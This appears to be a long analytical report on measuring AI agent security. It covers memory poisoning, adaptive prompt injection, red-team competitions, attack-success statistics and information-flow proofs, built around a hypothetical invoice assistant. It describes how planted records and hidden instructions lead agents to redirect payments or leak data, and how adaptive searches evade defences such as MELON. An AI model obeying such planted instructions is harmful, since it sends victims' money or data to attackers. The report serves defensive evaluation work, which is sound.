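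How well agents repaired poisoned memories had little to do with how well they resisted attack. With OpenClaw and the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, replacing the built-in memory with the A-MEM system lowered the end-to-end attack rate only from 59.0% to 56.5%, but raised the rate of clean repairs from 46.3% to 87.6%. A-MEM did not help on other software. With GPT-5.5, agents using it repaired 93% of poisoned memories on OpenClaw but only 24% on Hermes. Each case ran only once per combination, so small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between OpenClaw and Hermes is far too large for that.

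### A disputed success rate

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* introduced MINJA, the best-known attack of this kind, in 2025. The attacker is an ordinary user who only sends requests and sees the answers, without accessing the memory directly. These requests lead the agent to write misleading records, which it later retrieves as examples when answering other users. The paper reports success rates of over 95% for getting the records into memory and over 70% on most datasets for the whole attack.

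Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack in January 2026 on an agent that answers questions about medical records. All staff share its memory. The attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's data. When the memory was empty before the attack, the agent gave the wrong patient's data in 62% of tests with GPT-4o-mini, fairly close to the original result. When the researchers put six correct records into memory before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to about 6%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 53% to zero.

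This happened because the agent retrieved the three stored requests whose text differed from the new question by the fewest characters. A genuine earlier question about the same patient closely resembles a new one, but a hostile record differs more because it also has to mention the second patient. The correct records therefore pushed the hostile ones out of the top three. Increasing the number of hostile requests from two to four made no significant difference. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, there was room for both kinds, and the attack's success rate with GPT-4o-mini went back up to 38%.

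The repeat does not establish that the true rate is 6% or that the original researchers exaggerated. It was small, with one pair of patients, one question and older models, and its figures don't all fit the 50 trials per setting that the paper describes (6.67%, for example, is not a possible share of 50). The paper also uses "injection success" inconsistently. For Llama, it measures whether the hostile records got into memory, and it stayed near 100%. For GPT-4o-mini, it reflects retrieval instead, and it fell to about 27% because the search no longer returned those records.

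More importantly, the attacker in the repeat didn't adapt his requests, which were written for an agent with an empty memory. Pulipaka and colleagues used their attack software to reword each false record so that a search would be more likely to return it, and an attacker who knew about the six correct records could try something similar. Nobody has shown whether that would restore the 62%, but a defence is weak if it depends on the attacker not adapting.

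If the correct records protected the agent by resembling the new question, their content probably matters more than their number, since records on unrelated subjects would rarely displace a hostile record from the search results. The invoice assistant would then be safest with suppliers it has paid many times and most exposed with new ones, for which the forger's might be the only record.

The type of task can change the result just as much. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, ran MINJA against agents based on GPT-4o in two test environments. It succeeded in 13.6% of cases in one and 60.0% in the other. An attack success rate applies only to the attack, memory, search setting and set of tasks that were tested, so the firm can't assume that either the 70% or the 6% holds for its own assistant. It can use the list of conditions that made the difference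 to design its own test, with a memory as full as the one its assistant has and the number of retrieved records the assistant actually uses.

### Attacks that wait, and attacks in pieces

A test can also miss an attack by stopping too soon. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the attacker plants hostile content in one interaction and a later, possibly harmless request triggers it. By definition, no harm occurs during the planting. The content may be stored in the agent's memory, in the text of a long session or in a reusable skill. *DriftGuard* (2026) lists several such attacks, including some that stay dormant until a conversation turns to a sensitive topic.

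The study of 2,614 simulated attacks covered four types, according to the researcher's own account in Homeland Security News Wire: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoors that wait for a trigger, and slow drift. Checks that looked at one step at a time could miss the backdoors and slow drift until their effects appeared in later interactions. The account gives no rates, so it is better evidence about how to check agents than about how large the risk is.

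The necessary length of the firm's test depends on how often its suppliers send bills. If a supplier bills every three months and the test ends 30 days after the forged letter, about two out of three tests will finish before the next bill arrives. The firm would record those attacks as failures even though they had not yet had a chance to succeed. It can avoid this by moving the simulated date forward until every supplier mentioned in a hostile letter has sent at least one bill.

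An agent's behavior can also become less safe gradually, over a series of tasks. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) put misleading records into agents' memories and gave them three related tasks in a row, storing each response before the next task. A simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful answers. With this feedback, the share of unsafe responses from DeepSeek V3.2 in tasks that used tools rose from 73.5% in the first round to 94.0% in the third. Without it, the share rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

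So most of the harm was there from the start, and the drift added to it. The rates are hard to compare with those of other studies because the researchers placed the misleading records in memory themselves, which skips the writing stage, and counted a response as unsafe even if it only failed to warn of the risk. The increase over the rounds is still a reason to measure more than the first task after an attack, especially if staff reward an assistant for being quick.

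An attacker can also split a message across several records. One record might state which company now handles a supplier's billing, and another might give that company's account number. Either record could be true, and the agent redirects a payment only when it uses both. *MemIncept* presents an attack that combines records in this way because effective hostile records tend to be conspicuous. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that lessons an agent has drawn from harmless tasks can together make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

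Even an accurate filter is unlikely to stop this if it judges each new record by itself, because there may be nothing wrong with any single record. The firm would have to check the records together, and the natural time to do so is when the assistant has retrieved them and proposed a payment. The firm could then check whether the supplier itself has confirmed the account, regardless of how many records seem to support it.

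### Success and severity

Attack success rates, like failure rates in benign tests, don't measure the size of each loss. Suppose one forged letter works 60% of the time on a $200 bill, and another works 10% of the time on a $50,000 bill. The first works six times as often, but its expected loss is $120, compared with $5,000 for the second.

Zou and colleagues measure severity by running the same tasks with clean memory and with altered memory and comparing the losses:

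$$\text{severity} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{clean}}\right]$$

The loss L is the share of a task's requirements that the agent fails to meet, so a severity of 0.10 means the agent misses ten percentage points more of the requirements on average. The researchers then chose attacks from a fixed set of changes to memory. Choosing the attacks most likely to succeed raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points compared with a random choice, but raised severity by only 0.013. Choosing for severity instead raised severity by 0.100.

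An attack can have a positive success rate and a negative severity. One older attack, AgentPoison, succeeded in 2.5% of cases against GPT-4o in one environment, but its severity was −0.069, meaning that agents did slightly better on average with the altered memory. The success rate counts tasks that the agent completed with clean memory and failed with altered memory, but ignores tasks where the opposite happened. The opposite can happen because an agent's performance varies from run to run, and an added record may occasionally help.

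Zou and colleagues give their attacker a lot of help. Before the real attack, the attacker can run up to 800 paired trials on copies of the agent and see the loss each time. Their measure also gives equal weight to each of a task's requirements, so a payment to a criminal would count the same as a missing line in a confirmation email. The firm could use the same comparison but replace L with the amount of money sent to the wrong account.

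### Which attacker a test covers

An average success rate across different kinds of attack doesn't show who could carry out each one. *MemForm* (2026) tested attacks at five points in the formation of a memory. With clean memory, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 0.2% of questions incorrectly. The attacks succeeded 48.7% to 82.3% of the time, depending on the point of interference, and 65.7% on average. According to the paper, this average is not a risk estimate for any one attacker, because each point requires different access.

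The table therefore gives a separate threat model for each of six attackers, taken from six studies. The last column shows the kind of claim a developer could make after a successful defence against each attacker, once the blanks are filled in from the test.

| Studied by | Access | Knowledge | Patience | Goal | Claim that a test would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | One document that the user gives the agent | How similar assistants respond, but not what is in this memory | One delivery, then absent | Steer a later task with a false record | At most __% of such documents lead to a harmful action in a related task |
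| *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) | One or two documents in a company's library | Cannot watch the agent at work | Waits for a later session | Send information to the wrong place | Instructions planted in the library cause at most __% of later messages to go astray |
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | An ordinary user account on an agent with shared memory | Sees the answers to his own requests | Two to four requests | Corrupt another user's results | With a memory this full, __ requests change another user's results at most __% of the time |
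| Yang and colleagues | The result of one tool call | Which memory system the agent uses, and the outcome of rehearsals elsewhere | One insertion, with effects over many tasks | Repeat an unwanted action | One hostile result causes harm in at most __% of runs of __ tasks |
| Yan and colleagues | Ordinary tasks | Reads the lessons that the agent stores from them | Many tasks, each chosen after the last | Weaken the agent's refusals | __ tasks of this kind raise unsafe compliance by at most __ points |
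| Zou and colleagues | One record, through the normal route | Losses measured on copies of the agent | Hundreds of trials beforehand | Cause the greatest loss | The most damaging record found costs at most __ on average |

A claim from one row applies to another only if the tested attacker could do everything the other attacker can. Results for an attacker with a user account don't necessarily apply to one who supplies documents, because the agent may treat a document as untrusted and a user's request as an order, or the firm may filter one channel and not the other. Similarly, a test with a single forged letter doesn't cover a forger who sends twenty.

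Like the attacker in the first row, the firm's forger can write to the assistant but can't see its memory. Unlike that attacker, he knows from old invoices what the next task will be, and he can tell whether he succeeded by whether the money arrives. The firm should therefore let its testers see the supplier's past invoices and learn the outcome of each attempt before they write the next letter. A dismissed employee who had kept a copy of the software would be closer to the attacker in the last row, and the firm would need a separate test, or a limit on payments to new accounts, before it made any claim about him.

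## What red-teaming shows when it succeeds and when it fails

The invoice firm has an upper bound on its assistant's ordinary mistakes but no evidence of how the assistant would respond to forgers. To get that evidence, the firm has to let people attack a copy of the assistant. Armies and computer security teams have long tested themselves this way, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that AI systems would benefit from it too.

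### The search loop

Suppose the firm hires two testers. They decide to try to get money into an account they control by sending letters to the assistant's mailbox. They write a letter, let the assistant process it along with the supplier's next bill, and check the copy of the payment system to see where the money went. If it went to the supplier's account, they read the assistant's messages and tool calls to find out why. Perhaps the assistant rejected the letter because it quoted no invoice number. They write a better letter and try again, until one works or they run out of time.

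In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show that very different attacks share this loop, whether a person or a program runs it. In their software version, one language model writes eight hostile texts at a time, and another rates from 1 to 10 how close each came to the goal. A database stores the most promising texts and some unusual ones as material for the next round. The ratings matter because with only a yes or no, every attempt before the first success would look equally bad, and the search would have nothing to build on.

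The final judgment of whether an attack succeeded should depend on what changed outside the model, as it did in the tests by Chen and colleagues. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each test has a goal, a starting state and a script that afterwards checks the tool calls, files and accounts for the harm. Getting hostile text in front of the agent isn't enough to count as a success.

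### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Many developers test a defence only on a fixed list of attacks that worked on some earlier system. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences. Most were against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The rest were against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

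MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. The adaptive search raised this to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters tested, let through 71% of attacks when the agent's model was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Their results for GPT-5 Mini show best how little a fixed list can reveal. They used 80 combinations of a task and an attacker's goal, and allowed the search up to 800 attempts at each:

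| Defence | How it works | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts to the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| PIGuard | Filters text that looks hostile | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and compares its actions | 0% | 71% | 110 |

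The fixed attack failed every time, even against the undefended model. By the usual calculation, zero successes in 80 cases gives an upper bound of 3.7% on its success rate. That bound is correct for the one attack template, but an attacker who keeps rewriting the attack succeeds in three cases out of four.

The table also shows that the search succeeded less often against Spotlighting and PIGuard, but these defenses may only make attacks take more effort. Nasr and colleagues ran the search once per case, found that results varied a lot between runs, and expect that a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini in most cases too. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-5 Mini completed from 72% to 54%.

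Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker. MELON runs the agent on the user's task and again on a dummy task of summarizing text, and it relies on hostile instructions producing the same action in both runs. Against a Llama model with MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without details of the defence. With them, it soon began adding a note telling the agent to ignore the instructions if it was only summarizing the text, and success rose to 95%.

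The study doesn't show that every defence fails, because Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent decides its steps before reading any untrusted text. They excluded these designs because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. Such designs suit only some kinds of work, but where they apply, rewording the attack doesn't help the attacker.

Some developers have since included an adaptive attacker in training. In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), one model constructs hostile tasks and another learns to complete the legitimate part of them safely. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward, so when the defence improves, the attacker's reward falls and training pushes it to change its approach. The researchers report that the agent became more robust without losing general ability. An agent trained this way still needs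 testing by an attacker that was not used in its training, since Nasr and colleagues warn against treating any particular automated attack as the target for a defence.

The models available to attackers are also improving. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares several models as attackers, all using the same library of strategies against the same defender, Gemini 4 Argon. As an attacker, Argon was better than weaker models at rewording an attack without making the defender suspicious. A test from last year may therefore have used a much weaker model than an attacker could rent today.

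### Why the number of attempts belongs in the result

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but forgers can write more than once. If each letter has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose the firm has 100 suppliers, and the assistant accepts every forged letter about one of them and none about the other 99. The average success rate is again 1%. A forger who sends 100 letters about one randomly chosen supplier still has a 1% chance, because the letters all succeed or all fail. A forger who sends one letter about each supplier is certain to succeed.

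According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38% and more than 99%. The model evidently resisted some attacks or tasks much better than others, so extra attempts often went to cases where they had little chance of succeeding.

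An attacker who learns from each reply may be far more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, in which case the formula instead gives too low a figure. The only safe way to measure the success rate over 100 attempts is to run many separate series of 100 attempts, each started afresh.

Some developers now publish rates for more than one number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document on capabilities and safety that accompanied the model in July 2026, reports its largest gains in agent safety in resistance to prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these figures:

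| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | | 20.0% |

The first column alone would put Opus 5's risk at a tenth of the success rate that a modestly persistent attacker achieves. Not every developer reports the figures in the second column. About two months earlier, VentureBeat compared four developers' documents and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's gave a single score on known attacks, and Google's had no injection test.

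The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios that formed one part of the Opus 5 tests. That is a good result, but "solved" is too strong. Even if the 129 were a random sample of the scenarios browser agents encounter, the upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios would be 2.3%, and it would apply only to attackers no better than the one in the test.

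### What competitions add

Competitions bring in more people and ideas than a developer can get by hiring. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to get agents to break their own rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke every kind of rule at least once.

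Instructions hidden in data had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. This matters for the invoice assistant, which mostly reads what strangers send it.

The organisers kept 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. After one attempt, the models had broken between 20% and 60% of the rules. After ten attempts, most had broken close to 100%. Because the attacks had already succeeded before, these figures describe an attacker who starts with a collection of effective attacks.

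A successor competition focused on hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

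The 0.5% rate includes only attacks that caused the harmful action and left no trace of it in the agent's reply to the user. Only about 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions met the second condition, which implies that the model took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The corresponding rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 16%. These higher rates are the relevant ones for a firm that can't recall a payment, because it loses the money even if the agent reports the transfer.

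The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, advantages that few real attackers have. But the agent acted for only one turn after reading the hostile text, so the competition did not test whether a planted instruction would take effect in a later session.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026. It also lists a three-week public bug bounty on prompt injection against agent software in commercial use, which several developers sponsored.

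The number and skill of the attackers strongly affect the outcome. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On 29 cases that their software had also attacked, the participants together broke all 29, while the software broke 69%. Of the three people who tried every case, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the software. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which about 98% of active players solved the introductory task and only about 34% solved the last one. If the firm's two testers had been among the roughly 66% who did not solve it, they would have reported that the last defence held.

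### Automated testing and its judges

Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, and agents change every few weeks, so developers increasingly automate the whole process. Feng and colleagues use a program that reads the research literature and lists kinds of harm, methods of attack and environments such as email or payment services. The program combines one entry from each list into a test, then writes the starting state and the checking script. A control agent conducts the attack, changing its approach as the target responds. The published collection has 1,600 tests in 124 risk categories.

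Average attack success rates reached 93.9% on four widely used agent systems (OpenClaw, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code) when the attacker controlled both the user's messages and some of the tool results. That is far more access than a forger has, since the attacker can give the agent instructions as the firm's own accountant and has little need to forge a letter.

Automated search can also look for accidents. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) searches for settings that lead an agent to do harm although nobody asks it to. A program rewrites the files that hold the agent's personality, memory and routine tasks, under instructions not to hide commands in them. It tries up to 125 versions for each harmful action. *CONTRA* tested 473 popular add-ons for OpenClaw, with Gemma 4 as the model, and found a version that triggered the harmful action in 39.2% of 1,590 cases. Ordinary users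 don't search for the worst settings, so this figure is not the share of users who would suffer such harm, but a user might innocently choose the settings that the program finds.

A judge's false reports of harm matter more in a search than in a single test, because the search stops at the first reported success. If a judge wrongly reported harm in 1.5% of harmless runs, it would report at least one false success in 125 independent harmless runs 85% of the time. Nöther and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the harmful action had occurred, and compared its verdicts with people's on 200 runs, half of which it had labelled harmful. It was right in 98.5% of them. The most important figure is the share of reported successes that are real, and the check is reassuring on this, because three errors in 200 runs mean that at least 97 of the 100 runs labelled harmful really were.

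Searches for attacks can also exploit flaws in how the attacks are scored. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model that learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers checked all successful attacks by hand. In their contest, human judges also had to settle appeals because the automatic check sometimes made mistakes.

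For the invoice assistant, a script can check the account numbers, which avoids most of this trouble. For leaks of confidential prices, the firm would need people to check a sample of both the verdicts that found a leak and the verdicts that found none.

### What a failed attack is worth

A forged letter that gets money out of the copied payment system proves a weakness if a real forger could have sent it, just as one wrong payment proves a weakness in a benign test. A failed rerun doesn't disprove the weakness, because a forger whose letter works half the time can send it again. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when they reran them on the same model.

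When every attack fails, the firm can say only that the assistant withstood this much effort from these testers, with the access they had. Suppose the testers send 300 forged letters and none works. If such letters succeed independently at a fixed rate, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is about 1%. The bound doesn't cover more skilled forgers, and at a 1% rate, even a forger of the same skill who sent another 300 letters would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

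How much the failure should reassure the firm depends on how good the testers are at finding weaknesses. Say the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant has a weakness a forger could exploit. If the testers would find 90% of such weaknesses, their failure lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.1}{0.5\times 0.1+0.5}\approx 9\%$$

If they would find only 20%, it lowers the chance to 44%, and the firm has learned almost nothing.

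The firm can estimate its testers' detection rate by making ten versions of the assistant, each with a known weakness, such as one that skips the telephone check for old suppliers, and counting how many the testers break. If they break nine, their true detection rate could still be as low as 61%, which would leave a 28% chance of an undiscovered weakness in the real assistant. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than natural ones. Even so, if the testers miss most of the planted weaknesses, their failure to break the real assistant is weak evidence that it is safe.

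### Coverage

A red team's report should also state where the team looked. For an agent with memory, four dimensions matter most: the channel, the attacker's goal, the budget, and the number of sessions between the hostile input and the last check for harm. The invoice assistant has at least four channels (letters, invoice attachments, staff messages and replies from the accounting software). With three goals, two budgets and three lengths of time, there are 72 combinations. After a few weeks of testing, part of the firm's grid might look like this:

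| Channel | Goal | Budget | Time until the last check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Redirect a payment | 300 letters, testers see each outcome | Same session | None worked |
| Letter | Redirect a payment | 60 letters, testers see each outcome | Until the supplier's next bill | 2 worked |
| Letter | Learn another supplier's prices | 100 letters, testers see each reply | Same session | None worked |
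| Attachment | Redirect a payment | 2,000 automated attempts | Same session | None worked |
| Attachment | Redirect a payment | | Until the supplier's next bill | Not tested |
| Accounting software | Any | | | Not tested |

The 300 failed letters in the first row are weak evidence about the second row, where the assistant had time to store an account number and come back to it. Once the firm has repaired the weakness behind the two successes, it should mark that row as untested, since nobody has attacked the repaired version. The firm can also use the blank rows to find channels it hasn't tested. If replies from the accounting software can change an account number, the firm should either test that channel or block it from changing account numbers.

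A filled row means only that someone has tried attacks of that kind. There are endless ways to word a letter, so no number of attempts covers a row completely, and the firm can't add the rows up into a percentage of all attacks. With 72 combinations and limited money, it should start with those where the possible loss is large and the attacker is likely to exist.

### Testing memory over many sessions

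Red-teaming an agent with memory is slower than red-teaming a chatbot. As the studies of memory attacks showed, a hostile record may have no effect until a particular task comes up, so testers have to follow each attempt with a series of tasks that could trigger it. Computing time is seldom the obstacle. If the firm follows each of 200 letters with 20 ordinary tasks and three bills from the supplier, and each step takes 30 seconds, the 4,800 steps, including reading the letters, take 40 hours on one copy of the assistant or 24 minutes on 100 copies. The testers' time is scarcer, because they have to wait for the last bill before they know how to improve the letter.

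Testers can save some of that time by copying the memory right after the assistant has read the letter and trying several continuations from the copies, such as a bill the next day, a bill after three months, or a manager's question about the supplier. If only one of these leads to a wrong payment, they have found the trigger.

The testers also have to decide whether to reset the assistant's memory between attempts. Resetting it tests each letter on its own, while keeping it lets records of earlier letters build up, as they would with a real forger who keeps writing. Five failed letters might leave five records that all mention the same false account, and the sixth could succeed because the number now looks familiar. The sixth could also be less likely to succeed if the assistant has stored a warning about the sender. The firm needs to run both versions of the test and should not pool their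 results.

After a successful attack, the team should check that the firm can repair the damage, which agents often failed to do on their own in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The testers can have someone attempt the repair, then replay the bills that led to the wrong payment and compare every other supplier's account number with the signed contracts. They should also search the memory for records the assistant derived from the false one. Finally, they should attack the repaired assistant again with new letters, since the old letter may fail only because the developers blocked its exact wording.

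### Grading the attacker

Computer security has a way to turn "withstood this effort" into a grade. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, evaluators look for attacks and score each one that works by what it demands of the attacker. The score, called attack potential, adds up points for five factors. This is how two attacks on the invoice assistant might score with the standard's general point table:

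| Factor | Forger with old invoices | Former employee with a copy of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Opportunity for access | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 8 | 18 |

An attack that scores fewer than 10 points requires only "basic" potential. From 10 to 13 points it requires "enhanced-basic" potential, from 14 to 19 "moderate", and from 20 to 24 "high". The easiest attack that works determines the grade. If the forger's attack works, the assistant doesn't resist even basic attackers. If the evaluators find nothing easier than the former employee's attack, the assistant resists basic and enhanced-basic attackers but not moderate ones. The firm can compare this grade with the attackers it expects.

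Research on agents usually describes attackers differently. Nasr and colleagues classify them by access, from those who see only the agent's output to those who can inspect the model. They assume attackers have plenty of computing power and deliberately ignore how hard a defence is to break, because they want to know whether it can be broken at all. That is a sensible question for a researcher who doubts a defence, but a firm choosing between two imperfect defences also needs to know whether each would take hours or months to break.

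The point table would need some changes before it could be applied to agents. It rates people's expertise, but an amateur with a strong attacking model may perform like an expert. It also suits attacks that work reliably once they are found, whereas an attack on an agent may need 50 attempts, each of which could alert the firm. Smart cards have their own version of the table, and agents would probably need one too. Until one exists, the firm can at least report the five factors for every attack that worked.

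### Whether red-team results can be compared

Critics of red-teaming can object, with good evidence, that its results are neither comparable nor repeatable. The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in Dziemian and colleagues' competition and 2.5% when they replayed a collection of successful attacks against the model. In the test that The Decoder describes, the rate was 4.7% for a single attempt and 63.0% for 100 attempts. All of these figures may be correct, because the tests differed in who attacked, how often, with which texts and what counted as success.

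Comparisons within one contest can mislead too. When Nasr and colleagues had people attack Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with the Spotlighting defence. Spotlighting probably did not make the model that much weaker. Participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge and could reuse what had worked elsewhere, so the two groups of submissions probably differed.

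Replaying the same attacks on every system would make results repeatable, but it would also bring back the weakness of fixed lists. The choice of attacks can also decide the result. In experiments by Dziemian and colleagues, none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A list of attacks that had worked on weak models would therefore make a strong model look nearly invulnerable.

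The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust rankings compiled from different tests and small differences between published rates, but it has less force against large differences within one test. The order of the models stayed largely the same throughout the competition, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the success rate of attacks on a model and how many people attacked it. The gap between 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts is also hard to explain by chance alone, although a different attacker might narrow it.

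The objection doesn't apply to a single confirmed success, which needs no comparison. If the testers' letter got the assistant to move the money, the firm has to repair the assistant, whatever the success rate was. It can keep that letter and rerun it after every update to check whether that weakness has returned. To find new weaknesses, it needs fresh attacks with the same budget each time, ideally from people who did not write the earlier letters.

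## What formal verification and run-time certificates prove

Red-teamers can try only some of the endless ways to word a forged letter. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, but only for a system and a property that someone can describe exactly. Language models are a poor fit because they behave randomly and "in weakly specified ways" (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Nobody has defined exactly what makes a letter a forgery, so no proof can show that the invoice assistant's model will recognise one.

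A gate can be a short program with an exact rule, such as never paying an account that is not on a list. Current proofs about agents therefore focus on this kind of software. They show that the software around the model prevents certain outcomes almost regardless of what the model does.

### A proof for the invoice assistant

Suppose the firm attaches a label to every piece of text and every number that the assistant handles. The label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the software follows four rules:

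1. Account numbers that staff enter from signed contracts get T. Everything that arrives from outside, including letters, bills and attachments, gets U.
2. Anything made from other items gets U if at least one of those items has U. This applies to summaries, copied numbers and new memory records. Whatever the model writes counts as made from everything in its input.
3. Storing, retrieving or deleting an item never changes a label.
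4. The gate makes a payment only if the account number has T, or if a member of staff confirms that number for that payment.

The firm wants to show that two statements are true after any number of steps. Statement A is that every item made wholly or partly from outside material has U. Statement B is that staff confirmed every payment to an account number made from outside material.

Before the first step, the memory holds only numbers from contracts and the assistant has paid nobody, so both statements are true. Now suppose they are true after n steps. The next step must be one of the following:

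- Something arrives from outside. Rule 1 gives it U.
- The assistant makes a new item. If any ingredient came from outside, that ingredient already has U by statement A, so rule 2 gives the new item U as well.
- The assistant stores, retrieves or deletes something. By rule 3, the labels stay as they were.
- The assistant proposes a payment. If the account number came from outside, it has U by statement A, so rule 4 requires a confirmation.

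Both statements are therefore still true after n + 1 steps, and by induction they are true after any number of steps.

The proof applies to every letter that anyone could send, however skilled the forger. The model may treat the whole letter as true, store the false number and repeat it in ten other records over six months, but the number will still be marked U when it reaches the gate.

In this form the system is almost useless, because staff would have to confirm all 10,000 payments a month. The model has to read a bill to pay it, so by rule 2 any account number it then writes is labelled U. The firm can avoid this by keeping account numbers away from the model. The model writes "pay supplier 47", and separate software copies the account number and its label from supplier 47's record. A number from a signed contract then keeps its T label. The bill still influences which supplier the model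 picks and how much it pays, and the proof doesn't cover either choice.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof fails if an item gets the wrong label. A clerk might type an account number from a forged letter into the form meant for signed contracts, and the software would mark it T. Labelling is generally hard because most data doesn't come with labels. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it, but a firm has no list of future attacks. They also mention relabelling a document as trusted after an attack detector has passed it, and warn that this could weaken the guarantee. The proof would then depend on detectors like those Dash and colleagues tested, which missed many false statements.

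An attacker who can edit the memory store might change a U to a T. Wang and colleagues surveyed how agents record the origins of their data and found few systems that reported protecting those records against tampering.

A number can also be correctly labeled but outdated. If a supplier has changed banks since signing its contract, the old number still has the label T, because the label records only where the number came from, and the assistant will pay it without asking. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between information that influences an action and information that supports it. This problem involves no attacker, and the firm would need something like AMV-Guard's checks to address it.

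In the proof, a confirmation counts the same whether the clerk telephoned the supplier or clicked a button without looking. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests can tire people out and expose them to manipulation. If 20 forged letters a month led to confirmation requests and staff carelessly approved 5% of them, the firm would pay a forger once a month on average. The theorem would still be true, because staff would have confirmed each of those payments.

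Finally, the proof covers only payments that go through the gate. Payments could bypass it if the accounting software has its own standing orders, or if a developer later gives the assistant a second payment tool. Such gaps can be hard to notice even in carefully designed systems, including the best-known label-based defence.

### CaMeL and its gaps

Tracking labels in this way is called information-flow control, and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues applied it to agents in CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and returns limited pieces of data, such as a client's name, but can't call tools.

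The privileged model writes its plan as a small program. For the invoice assistant, the program might read the new bill, extract the supplier's name and the amount, look up the account number, and pay. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call. A forged letter can supply a false value, but it can't add a step to the program.

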